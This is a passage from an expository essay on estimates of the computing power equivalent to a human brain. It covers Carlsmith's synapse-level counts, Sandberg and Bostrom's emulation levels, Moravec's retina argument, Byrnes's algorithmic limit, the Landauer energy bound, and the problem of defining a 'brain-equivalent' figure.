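Carlsmith also estimates, with a question mark, that running the detailed simulation these networks imitate would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He multiplies the seven-layer network's FLOP/s by about 1,000, a very loose factor based on a report that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation. But running time is a poor guide to the number of operations. The direct count of about 770 million FLOP/s per cell, or several times that, gives a much lower total of about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s or a few times more, which is probably nearer the truth.

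Models of whole populations of neurons might need far fewer operations. Recordings show that the activity of a group of neurons can usually be described with far fewer variables than the group has neurons. Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar put the number at about ten for a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith says that summarising groups in this way could greatly reduce the operation count, but he doesn't calculate by how much.

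The reduction in computation depends on how many connections each population has. The last row of the table assumes 100 million populations, each receiving signals from 100 others and processing them 100 times a second. With 1,000 connections each, the total rises to 10¹³ FLOP/s, and with 100,000 it reaches 10¹⁵. Simulating populations instead of single neurons therefore doesn't necessarily take less computation than the lower spike-based estimates.

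### Levels from populations to molecules

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain into a computer. They did not know how much detail a copy would need, so they estimated the computation required at several levels of detail.

| Level | Items to update | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
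|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
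| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10²⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The highest figure in this table is 10⁴³ FLOP/s, although some summaries give the highest as 10³⁰, which is also in the table. Going from protein complexes to single molecules multiplies the number of items by 10,000 and the number of updates by a billion. Sandberg and Bostrom also included a quantum level but gave no figure for it.

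Not all of the arithmetic is correct. As Carlsmith noticed, the numbers for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. For electrical activity, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that each compartment needs 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹, but their total of 10²² assumes 1,000 FLOPs every tenth of a millisecond. In an appendix, they multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10,000 compartments and by the 1,200 operations that Izhikevich counted for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, and got 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But Izhikevich's count covers only one millisecond, so the answer should be 1.2 × 10²¹.

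Figures can also change when one author reports another's. Jack Tuszynski based an estimate on microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape. Sandberg and Bostrom list his result as 10²⁸ FLOP/s, while Carlsmith lists it as 10²¹.

These mistakes are small compared with the table's range of 28 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and Bostrom held a workshop in 2007 that included an informal poll on which levels were most plausible. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies the future of AI, reports that participants favored the levels at 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. These still span a factor of ten million, and the poll covered only people interested enough in brain emulation to attend.

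The low end of the workshop's range is above the high end of Carlsmith's, partly because the two projects had different aims. Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in calling a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

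Carlsmith needs only the right outputs, though across a huge range of tasks, so a simulation would be enough for him. Someone who wants an emulation has a reason to include more detail. But the definition of emulation refers to a "chosen" level, so it doesn't determine which row of the table to use.

### Storing the weights and moving the data

A computer with enough FLOP/s may still have too little memory to run the model. The V100 graphics processor can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would be enough for 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike a second, at one FLOP per spike. But storing one byte for each synaptic weight takes 100 terabytes, and the larger version of the V100 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights would take about 3,000 of these processors, which together would have about 3,000 times the arithmetic capacity the model needs.

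Fetching the weights is also slow. The V100 can read about 900 billion bytes a second from its memory. If each addition needs a new one-byte weight, it can do at most that many additions a second, less than 1% of its capacity. The processors must also send spikes to one another, because a neuron stored on one may have synapses on hundreds of others.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought a spiking model would need far more memory than this, about 8,000 terabytes, because they assumed ten times as many synapses and eight bytes for each. Half of those bytes record which neurons the synapse connects.

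Izhikevich's 2005 simulation, which regenerated its connections instead of storing them, had 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. His 27 processors, each running at 3 billion clock cycles a second, took 50 days to simulate one second of activity, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ cycles in total. That is within the range for updating every synapse each millisecond, although a clock cycle is not a FLOP and many of the cycles went to regenerating the connections.

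More detailed models can take much more computer time. In 2006, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer. One simulated second took 5,942 seconds, in which the machine could in theory have performed about 6 million FLOPs per synapse. The program probably used only part of this capacity, so this figure would overstate how much arithmetic the model needed.

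Computers have improved a great deal since then. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system, and that researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, though with simplified biology. They say the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains are memory and the connections between processors, ahead of arithmetic, but they consider the shortage of data a more fundamental problem. Researchers rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings from the same animal, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation must include.

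### Why the count might be too high

A brain may use many neurons to represent a variable that a computer could store as one number. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested to Carlsmith that this redundancy is probably there because individual neurons are unreliable. Suppose 100 neurons represent an object's speed, and each connects to all of another 100 neurons that represent the same speed. Those connections require 10,000 synapses, but a program could copy the speed in one step.

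But neurons that look redundant in one experiment may still do different things in other situations. Laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, which may not require their neurons to vary in many ways. To justify replacing the 100 neurons with one number, a modeller would have to show that the simpler model can also do harder tasks.

The count may also be too high because it is at the wrong level of detail, like the count of the V100's transistors. Nobody knows whether a count for the brain has this error, or how large it would be.

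A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum, which normally contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and according to some reports their intelligence is only mildly affected, if at all. Carlsmith doesn't think this justifies cutting the estimate by 80%. The cerebellum accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use, and it may contain a fairly small share of the synapses. People without one also often have trouble controlling their movements, and Carlsmith's figure has to cover tasks such as calligraphy and neurosurgery.

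Engineers also have more freedom than evolution did. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts, grow from a single cell and work with slow components, and evolution could not start again with a new design. Some of what the brain does may be a way of coping with these limits, and a computer wouldn't need to copy that part. But Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has added.

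### Why the count might be too low

Certain neurons in an owl's hearing system change their firing rate when the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears changes by less than 10 microseconds. If the whole brain had to be simulated in 10-microsecond steps, a program would have to update everything 100 times as often as with one-millisecond steps. Carlsmith replies that such cells may be rare, or may achieve their timing precision by combining many less precise inputs.

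Dendrites could also add more than he allowed for. Jason Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that in living rats, dendrites produced spikes five times as often as the cell body during sleep and ten times as often while the animals explored. Spikes use energy, so the dendritic ones probably do something important. But several of the experts thought that adding a few subunits to each model neuron would be enough. The Branch-ELM result also suggests that a fairly compact model can represent even a cell with very active dendrites.

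Molecules inside neurons may do complicated work during learning. Upinder Bhalla has suggested that chemical reactions perform about a million "computations" a second in each neuron. At one FLOP each, the whole brain would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the most that Carlsmith allows for learning, and at 100 FLOPs each it would need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Konrad Kording argued that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses as it learns, and it has considerably more channels than synapses.

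Many of these reactions take seconds or minutes, so a program might not have to update them often. But it may still have to track quantities that vary quickly, because a slow change can depend on them. There is some evidence that simulating more complex synapses need not take much more computation. Christos Kaplanis and colleagues used Benna and Fusi's model to add 30 variables to each connection in an artificial learning system, and the system took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

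Glia are about as numerous as neurons, and some of them appear to process information. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes gather evidence that the animal's actions are having no effect, and then change its behaviour. If simulating a glial cell took as much computation as simulating a neuron, including them all would only double the estimate. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests a smaller role. But a single human astrocyte may be in contact with about two million synapses, so simulating one could take more computation than simulating a neuron.

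Neuromodulators clearly affect what the brain does, but they tend to act slowly and on whole groups of cells. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptide, a type of large signalling molecule. Carlsmith therefore expects neuromodulators to add little to the operation count. Eve Marder, who studies the neural circuits that control the crab's stomach, warned him against separating fast and slow processes too neatly, because they interact. A model that had to update every slow chemical as often as the membrane potential could need a very large number of operations.

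Current can pass through electrical synapses all the time, so Eliasmith suggested that a program should update them at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, an electrical synapse would need 1,000 updates in the time that a chemical synapse receives one spike. Electrical synapses would then need as many operations in total as chemical synapses even if they were 1,000 times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts seem to regard their role as minor, which is weaker evidence than a count of them would be.

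Carlsmith argues that the many possible reasons the estimate is too low are not independent, so the chance that at least one is right is lower than it would be if they were. If dendrites turn out to be simple, for example, the machinery in synapses is more likely to be simple too. Errors that make the estimate too high could also cancel out some of those that make it too low.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

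Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and put the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he noted that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

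The high figure is also less secure today than the low one. Carlsmith's main evidence that a neuron might need so much computation was the seven-layer network, but Branch-ELM has since done the same job with about a thousandth of the computation. That removes much of the support for a requirement near 10²¹, though it doesn't show that 10¹⁵ is enough.

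## Estimates from function, energy and communication

A modeller who counts operations synapse by synapse must first choose a level of detail. Carlsmith's other three methods start from a job that computers can already do, the brain's energy supply, or the rate at which the brain moves signals. In most cases, the modeller still has to choose a model at a later step, even though each method seems to offer a figure that doesn't depend on how neurons compute.

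### Moravec's retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain through the axons of about a million ganglion cells, which form the optic nerve. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought he could put a price on its work because programmers had already written similar operations for robots. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treated each ganglion cell as a detector that reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second:

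1 million cells × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* describes an earlier version of the calculation, which scaled up by the number of neurons instead and gave 10¹³.

Carlsmith found that the scaling factor from the retina to the whole brain could be anywhere from 1,000, based on neuron counts, to a million, based on synapse counts. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ, with Moravec using 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar 0.4 grams. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain are built differently, and preferred to count neurons.

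The estimate also depends on what the retina does. Neuroscientists now know that it anticipates the path of a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold in a day. Moravec's programs did none of this. The rate of ten images a second is also questionable, because people can see a light flickering at up to about 50 times a second.

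Moravec acknowledged that his figure allowed only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating the computing power needed by efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at a time. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) explained that the requirement would rise, "maybe a lot", if a program had to represent every neuron. It would fall if programmers could imitate units larger than an edge detector, though he expected such programs to be harder to find. His estimate therefore assumes that the brain is described at the level of edge detectors.

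### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

Later researchers trained artificial networks to predict when ganglion cells fire in response to natural scenes. In 2019, Stephen Baccus and his colleagues described a three-layer convolutional network for salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recordings, compared with a reliability of about 0.8 for the cells themselves. In 2017, Eleanor Batty and colleagues described a recurrent network that captured about 80% of the explainable variation in the firing of primate cells.

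Baccus's network needs about 20 billion FLOP/s to predict one cell's activity. Most of this computation processes the image, and many cells can share the results, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 22.4 billion FLOP/s. Carlsmith used the per-cell figure with sharing, about 10 million FLOP/s, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. Without sharing, the same network would need 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. For Batty's network, he assumed a separate copy for every cell, at about 100 million FLOP/s each, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He was unsure how either network would scale to a whole retina.

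| Scaled from retina to brain by | Factor | Moravec's programs (10⁹ per second) | Baccus's network (10¹³) | Batty's network (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³–10⁴ | 10¹²–10¹³ | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³–10⁵ | 4 × 10¹²–10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷–10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵–10⁶ | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹–10²⁰ |

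For the same piece of tissue, the networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as many operations as Moravec's programs. Carlsmith would be surprised if the functions that Moravec left out accounted for the whole gap. Some of it probably arises because Moravec wanted to find edges and movement, whereas the networks have to reproduce each cell's spikes.

The networks may also be larger than necessary, like the first network that imitated a cortical neuron. An image classifier from 2019 could label ten colour pictures a second, each 224 pixels square, using about 10 billion FLOP/s. That is half what Baccus's network used on a black-and-white patch 50 pixels square. On the other hand, both retina networks were trained on a narrow range of scenes, and neither adapts to changing light.

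The retina may also not be typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, and it has fewer connections and less feedback, so scaling up from it could give too low a figure. Moravec suspected the figure would be too high, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina researchers Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it. Carlsmith treated the estimates from the two networks as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than his mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

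### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith made a similar estimate from the visual cortex. Networks trained to label photographs predict some of the activity there, so he treated such a network as doing part of the cortex's work. His example, EfficientNet-B2, uses about a billion FLOPs per picture. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, the correct label is among its top five guesses 95% of the time, roughly the human score. People can recognise about ten images a second, and running the network at that rate would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

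To get from there to a whole brain, he needed two more numbers. One is *s*, the share of the brain's capacity that goes into comparable work. The other is *f*, the factor by which the network's computation would have to increase to classify images as well as people really do:

whole-brain FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × *f* / *s*

| Estimate | Part of the brain assumed to do this work | *s* | *f* | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
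| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1–1% | 10 | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01–0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of the primary visual cortex | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Both numbers are guesses. Carlsmith based the factor of 100 on a larger network that coped better with unusual photographs, and said he had pulled the further factor of ten "out of thin air". He could not measure *s* by counting neurons, because no known part of the cortex only classifies images. A mouse's movements and its estimate of where it is in a maze both affect activity in its primary visual cortex. In a study of 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons.

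The share may not even be a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. There may be no true fraction to estimate, in which case even "at least a millionth" has no basis. The resources a brain uses for a task can also be a poor guide to the FLOPs the task needs. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, although a computer can do it in one FLOP. Recognising objects is a fairer test, because there was evolutionary pressure for brains to do it well.

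The estimates also depend on the task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and labels several objects in a picture, uses about 300 times as many FLOPs per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from EfficientDet-D7 with the same *f* and *s* would multiply every figure in the table by about 300.

These calculations reflect what vision networks could do in 2020. Current systems can also describe a picture or answer questions about it, so a new comparison would use a different task, operation count and share of the brain.

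Other functional estimates rely on the same kind of guess. Eric Drexler estimated 10¹² FLOP/s from a speech recogniser, assuming it did the work of at least 0.1% of the brain, and 10¹³ FLOP/s from a translation system, assuming it did the work of 1%. Ray Kurzweil estimated 10¹⁴ calculations per second from a program that located sounds.

A functional estimate doesn't require choosing a model of the tissue being replaced. If a program does everything the retina does for the brain, it doesn't matter how the retina does it. But someone still has to specify the tissue's function and decide how much of the brain that function represents.

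### Byrnes's argument from the brain's algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases his estimate on the kind of algorithm he thinks the brain runs. In 2023, he argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit on the computing power needed for an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, once programmers have learned how to build one and had a few years to make it efficient. A single high-end gaming graphics card could already supply nearly that much.

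Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses, but thinks 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second is more likely than anything higher. He allows one FLOP for each. He expects that a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm would need far fewer FLOPs, perhaps a hundredth as many, though he says he offers no justification for that factor. He argues that, as with the 6502, imitating a machine's parts takes far more computation than doing its job. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate a pocket calculator multiplying them.

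He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it almost perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz computer. Less faithful imitations had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz computers, usually with a few corrections for particular games.

For the brain, Byrnes cites a theory that about ten neighbouring synapses must be active together to produce a spike in a dendrite. A program could represent each group with an AND and combine the groups with an OR, which would take much less than one FLOP per synapse. It might even replace the model neurons with serial numbers for the patterns they represent. But he doesn't claim that this is all real synapses do.

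David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought that each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, compared with about one in Byrnes's estimate. With 10¹⁴ synapses, Dalrymple's figure gives a total of about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His figure was higher mainly because of learning. He pictured about ten interacting variables in each compartment of a neuron, changing about 100 times a second. These may be too slow to affect what the neuron does next, but they can still affect what it learns. He said his figure would be much lower for a brain that didn't have to learn anything new.

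Another critic objected that a graphics card reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would bring the total to at least 10¹⁵, and updating them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Even if the card could skip the zeros, it would have to read synaptic weights about 100 times faster than its memory allows.

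Byrnes doubts that a program needs to store a number for every synapse. He first estimated that an adult brain holds about 10 gigabytes of information, and later considered 100 gigabytes. He reasoned partly by comparing the language areas of the cortex with language models, which hold similar knowledge. A commenter replied that this comparison is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language requires.

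The participants also disagreed about a direct comparison between the brain and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Byrnes calculated that GPT-3 uses about a tenth of the FLOPs that the brain's language areas use in 0.3 seconds, which he treated as the time a thought takes. His critic redid the calculation with other assumptions and found no clear difference.

Byrnes acknowledges that he chose a model. If the brain's algorithm is as simple as he thinks, his limit may well be generous, but nobody has written the program that would confirm it. Dalrymple's figure is 1,000 times higher because he has a different account of what a synapse does.

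### The energy limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Before a bit is erased, it can be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so two possible states have become one. The laws of thermodynamics do not let that disorder vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum energy for each bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is:

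1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most:

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

This limit holds whatever neurons are doing, but it applies to erased bits, so converting it to FLOP/s requires an estimate of how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP erases information because its inputs can't be recovered from its output. A sum of 8, for example, could come from 3 and 5 or from 2 and 6. If each FLOP erased a single bit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives about 10²¹ for operations on 8-bit numbers and about 10¹⁹ for current kinds of multiplier circuits. The second figure implies roughly 700 erased bits per operation.

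Those limits apply to a machine that does FLOPs. A brain might erase very few bits while doing something that would take a computer many FLOPs. Factoring shows this is possible in principle. A product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, and multiplying them gives back the product, so converting the product to its factors need not lose any information. Yet factoring one such 240-digit number took about 900 years of processor time at 2.1 gigahertz, or some 6 × 10¹⁹ clock cycles.

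Computers can avoid erasing bits in ordinary arithmetic too. A machine that turns 3 and 5 into 3 and 8 has done the addition and can still recover the 5. In theory, a computer can do almost any calculation without erasing bits by keeping its intermediate results, copying the answer, and then running the steps backwards to clear its memory. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that the extra steps would not be a great burden, and that most of the difficulty lies elsewhere. Michael Frank, who studies reversible computing, thought some of the brain's processes might come close to working like this.

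The limit also cannot apply to every simulation of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain's individual molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s, yet the brain itself runs on 20 watts. The limit is relevant only to the method that does the brain's tasks adequately with the fewest FLOPs, and only if that method needs no more FLOPs than the brain erases bits. Several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought it would need far fewer. He divides their reasons into arguments about the brain's algorithm and arguments about its hardware.

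The argument from the algorithm is that the brain's steps discard information, as ordinary arithmetic does. A neuron may receive signals at thousands of synapses and respond only by firing or not firing, so many inputs lead to the same output. If a program can copy each step with no more FLOPs than the number of bits the step discards, the total FLOPs can't exceed the limit set by the brain's energy use. But a step that works like factoring would need more FLOPs than the number of bits it discards. To exclude such steps, one has to assume something about the brain's algorithm, which again means choosing a kind of model.

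The argument from hardware depends less on the algorithm. Dividing 20 watts among 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second gives each one between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹² joules, enough to erase between 7 million and 700 million bits. A model would therefore have to use at least 7 million FLOPs for every spike through a synapse to reach the limit, while Carlsmith's high estimate for synaptic transmission is 100.

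Much of the brain's energy probably goes to processes that erase no information. Peter Lennie estimates that maintaining neurons' resting voltages takes 28% of the energy used in the neocortex. Byrnes adds that an axon uses energy in proportion to its length, even though it only carries a signal from one place to another.

If the brain erases only a thousandth of the bits that its energy would allow, its tasks could require more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s only if each erased bit corresponded to more than 1,000 FLOPs of necessary work. Wasted energy therefore makes the limit harder to exceed, but not impossible. Carlsmith found the hardware arguments stronger than the algorithmic ones. He thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit, though he did not consider the method airtight.

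### Estimates from communication

Computers and brains both have to move information as well as process it. One measure of how well a computer moves information is traversed edges per second, the rate at which it can follow the links in a large network. AI Impacts applied this measure to the brain by counting each spike through a synapse as one link followed, which gave roughly 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ per second. The supercomputers it examined had about 500 FLOP/s for each traversed edge per second. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

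The second step assumes that the brain has the same ratio of computing to communication as a supercomputer. Engineers build supercomputers largely for heavy arithmetic, and much of their arithmetic capacity may sit idle while a program follows links. A supercomputer that matched the brain's communication would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s whether or not the brain's tasks needed that much.

Comparing the brain with the V100, a graphics processor released in 2017, gives a much lower figure. If the chip can move information at least as well as the brain, and the brain does no more computing than the chip for each bit it moves, then the brain's computing power is equivalent to at most the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

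Whether the V100 chip communicates as well as the brain depends on what counts as communication. A neuron that fires once a second, with timing accurate to a millisecond, sends about ten bits a second, because its spike can fall in any of 1,000 intervals and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons send 10¹² bits a second, and the V100 can read about 7 × 10¹² bits a second from its memory. But each spike goes to thousands of synapses. If every delivery counts separately, the brain moves 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bits a second, more than 100 times what the chip can read. Modellers have a reason to count every delivery if they think each synapse does something different with the spike, and a reason to count fewer than 10¹² bits a second if they think the neurons in a group all carry the same message.

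The two communication estimates differ by a factor of 100 to 3,000, mainly because they assume different balances between computing and communication. The 240-digit number, which takes only about 800 bits to write down, shows that no fixed balance holds for every task. Some experts still thought that neurons probably do fairly simple things because they receive and send so few bits. Carlsmith found this plausible but didn't know how to convert it into FLOP/s, and he did not vet the communication estimates.

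### How much the limits rule out

Of these methods, only the energy limit covers many models of the brain at once. It applies whether synapses are simple, dendrites are elaborate, or much of the computation happens in chemical reactions inside the cell, provided the brain's tasks need no more FLOPs than the number of bits it could erase. But at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, the limit is very loose. It is 70,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and 7 million times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that he thought was probably enough. It doesn't even rule out the estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s that came from modeling every neuron as a seven-layer network.

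The functional and communication estimates are lower, mostly between 10¹² and 10²⁰, but each holds only if its assumptions about the brain are right. None of the methods sets a minimum.

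## What a brain-equivalent figure refers to, and what forecasts do with it

People who quote a figure such as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s often call it the computing power "equivalent" to a human brain. When Carlsmith began his report, he thought this phrase might have an agreed meaning that he just hadn't come across. He later decided that it probably didn't, and that people slip between several different quantities without noticing. He sorted these into four concepts:

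- the fewest FLOP/s that could do the brain's tasks by any method
- the fewest that could do them in a way that resembles the brain
- the fewest that could do them with a system that people, or some other process, could actually find
- a measure of the brain's capacity that relies on some other analogy with computers.

### Trying the concepts on a computer

Carlsmith asked whether each concept gives one number and whether it depends on an arbitrary choice. He also used a test Paul Christiano had suggested, which is to apply the concept to a computer and see whether it gives the FLOP/s the computer actually performs. For the V100 graphics processor, the answer should be about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

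| Concept | One number? | Arbitrary? | Right for a V100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | Yes, once the tasks are fixed | No | Only if its program wastes nothing |
| Resembling the brain | Only once someone fixes the degree of resemblance | Usually | Usually not |
| Findable | Only once someone fixes who is searching, and how | Depends on the search | Not in general |
| Hardest task the hardware could be programmed to do | Yes, if "programming" has clear limits | Less than the others | Yes |

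Suppose a V100 uses all of its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to compute Fourier transforms of 1,024 values by the slow method, directly from the definition. The fast Fourier transform needs about a two-hundredth as many multiplications, so the minimum for this task is about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. This minimum measures the difficulty of the task, not the power of the chip. A brain may also do its tasks inefficiently, in which case the minimum FLOP/s for those tasks would understate its computing power.

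The minimum is also a poor guide to when people will build such a system. Carlsmith points out that if today's computers exceed the minimum, superintelligent aliens could do the brain's tasks on them. Human programmers might still take a very long time to learn how.

A findability condition addresses this problem. The condition might refer to the first system that people will actually build, a system they could build with a given amount of data and money, or one that a search like evolution would produce. Carlsmith prefers the first for forecasting because it refers to an actual future machine. But estimating that machine's FLOP/s requires judgements about research, training methods and data. Neuroscientists have no special knowledge of these, so the evidence from neurons and synapses is only indirectly relevant.

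Other analogies with computers tend to turn into one of the earlier concepts. The number of operations the brain performs per second depends on what counts as an operation. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, and both events could count. A tally of literal additions and multiplications might include a synapse adding to a membrane potential, but many other processes have no simple arithmetic equivalent. To include them, a modeller has to work out how closely to reproduce them and how many FLOPs that would take.

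### Why "the brain's algorithm" does not fix a number

Requiring a program to resemble the brain makes neuroscience more relevant, because it excludes shortcuts that brains don't use. But someone must then decide how much resemblance is enough. Simulating every molecule is presumably unnecessary. At the other extreme, the requirement would exclude very little if a program only had to divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, because each half could then work in the most efficient way possible, however unlike a brain.

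A vaguer standard, such as "reasonably brain-like", does not help, because it is unclear what would meet it. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by asking whether birds are reasonably plane-like. A modeller could instead list exact requirements, for example the brain's wiring and realistic rates of spiking, but not ion channels. This would give one number, but another modeller could defend a different list that gives a different number.

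A more principled approach is to count the FLOP/s needed to run the brain's own algorithm. In Marr's terms, the program would have to follow the same steps as the brain but could run on different hardware. If those steps had a single correct description, nobody would have to make an arbitrary list.

Carlsmith objects that "the algorithm" is clear only when someone has already written it down. Anyone with the full description of an image-recognition network can count its operations, but a physical machine comes with no such description and, like the 6502, may have several algorithmic levels at once. Carlsmith had not heard an adequate criterion for choosing among these levels.

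One possible criterion is to choose the lowest algorithmic level, since the higher levels all depend on it. But suppose researchers wired up a network of Izhikevich's simple model neurons like a brain, and it could do everything a person can do. They would have learned that the tasks don't require simulating ion channels, but not whether ion channels belong to the brain's algorithm or its implementation. Many modellers would see no reason to ask, since they are happy to leave out anything that doesn't affect the behaviour they care about.

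The lowest level also fails the test on a computer. If the V100's lowest level is its transistors, the count is about 200,000 times the chip's actual FLOP/s. Choosing the highest level can make the count lower than the actual FLOP/s, because a description that mentions only a chip's main components lets an engineer replace everything inside them with something more efficient.

### The case for a single figure

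Nick Beckstead, a colleague of Carlsmith's, suggested a stricter definition of resemblance. Under it, every state the program passes through must correspond to a state of the brain, and the program must move between these states as the brain does. This excludes the program with two super-efficient hemispheres, because its methods would presumably take it through states that correspond to no brain state.

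The definition needs a standard for how exact the correspondence must be, and it depends on which operations count as basic. A program that adds 1,000 synaptic inputs one at a time produces hundreds of intermediate totals. If the inputs reach a real neuron together, the neuron never has states corresponding to those totals. A defender could treat the whole sum as one basic operation, whose inner steps don't have to correspond to anything. But then someone else could treat all the work of a hemisphere as one basic operation, which brings back the problem that Beckstead wanted to solve. Carlsmith thought a definition of this general kind might still work.

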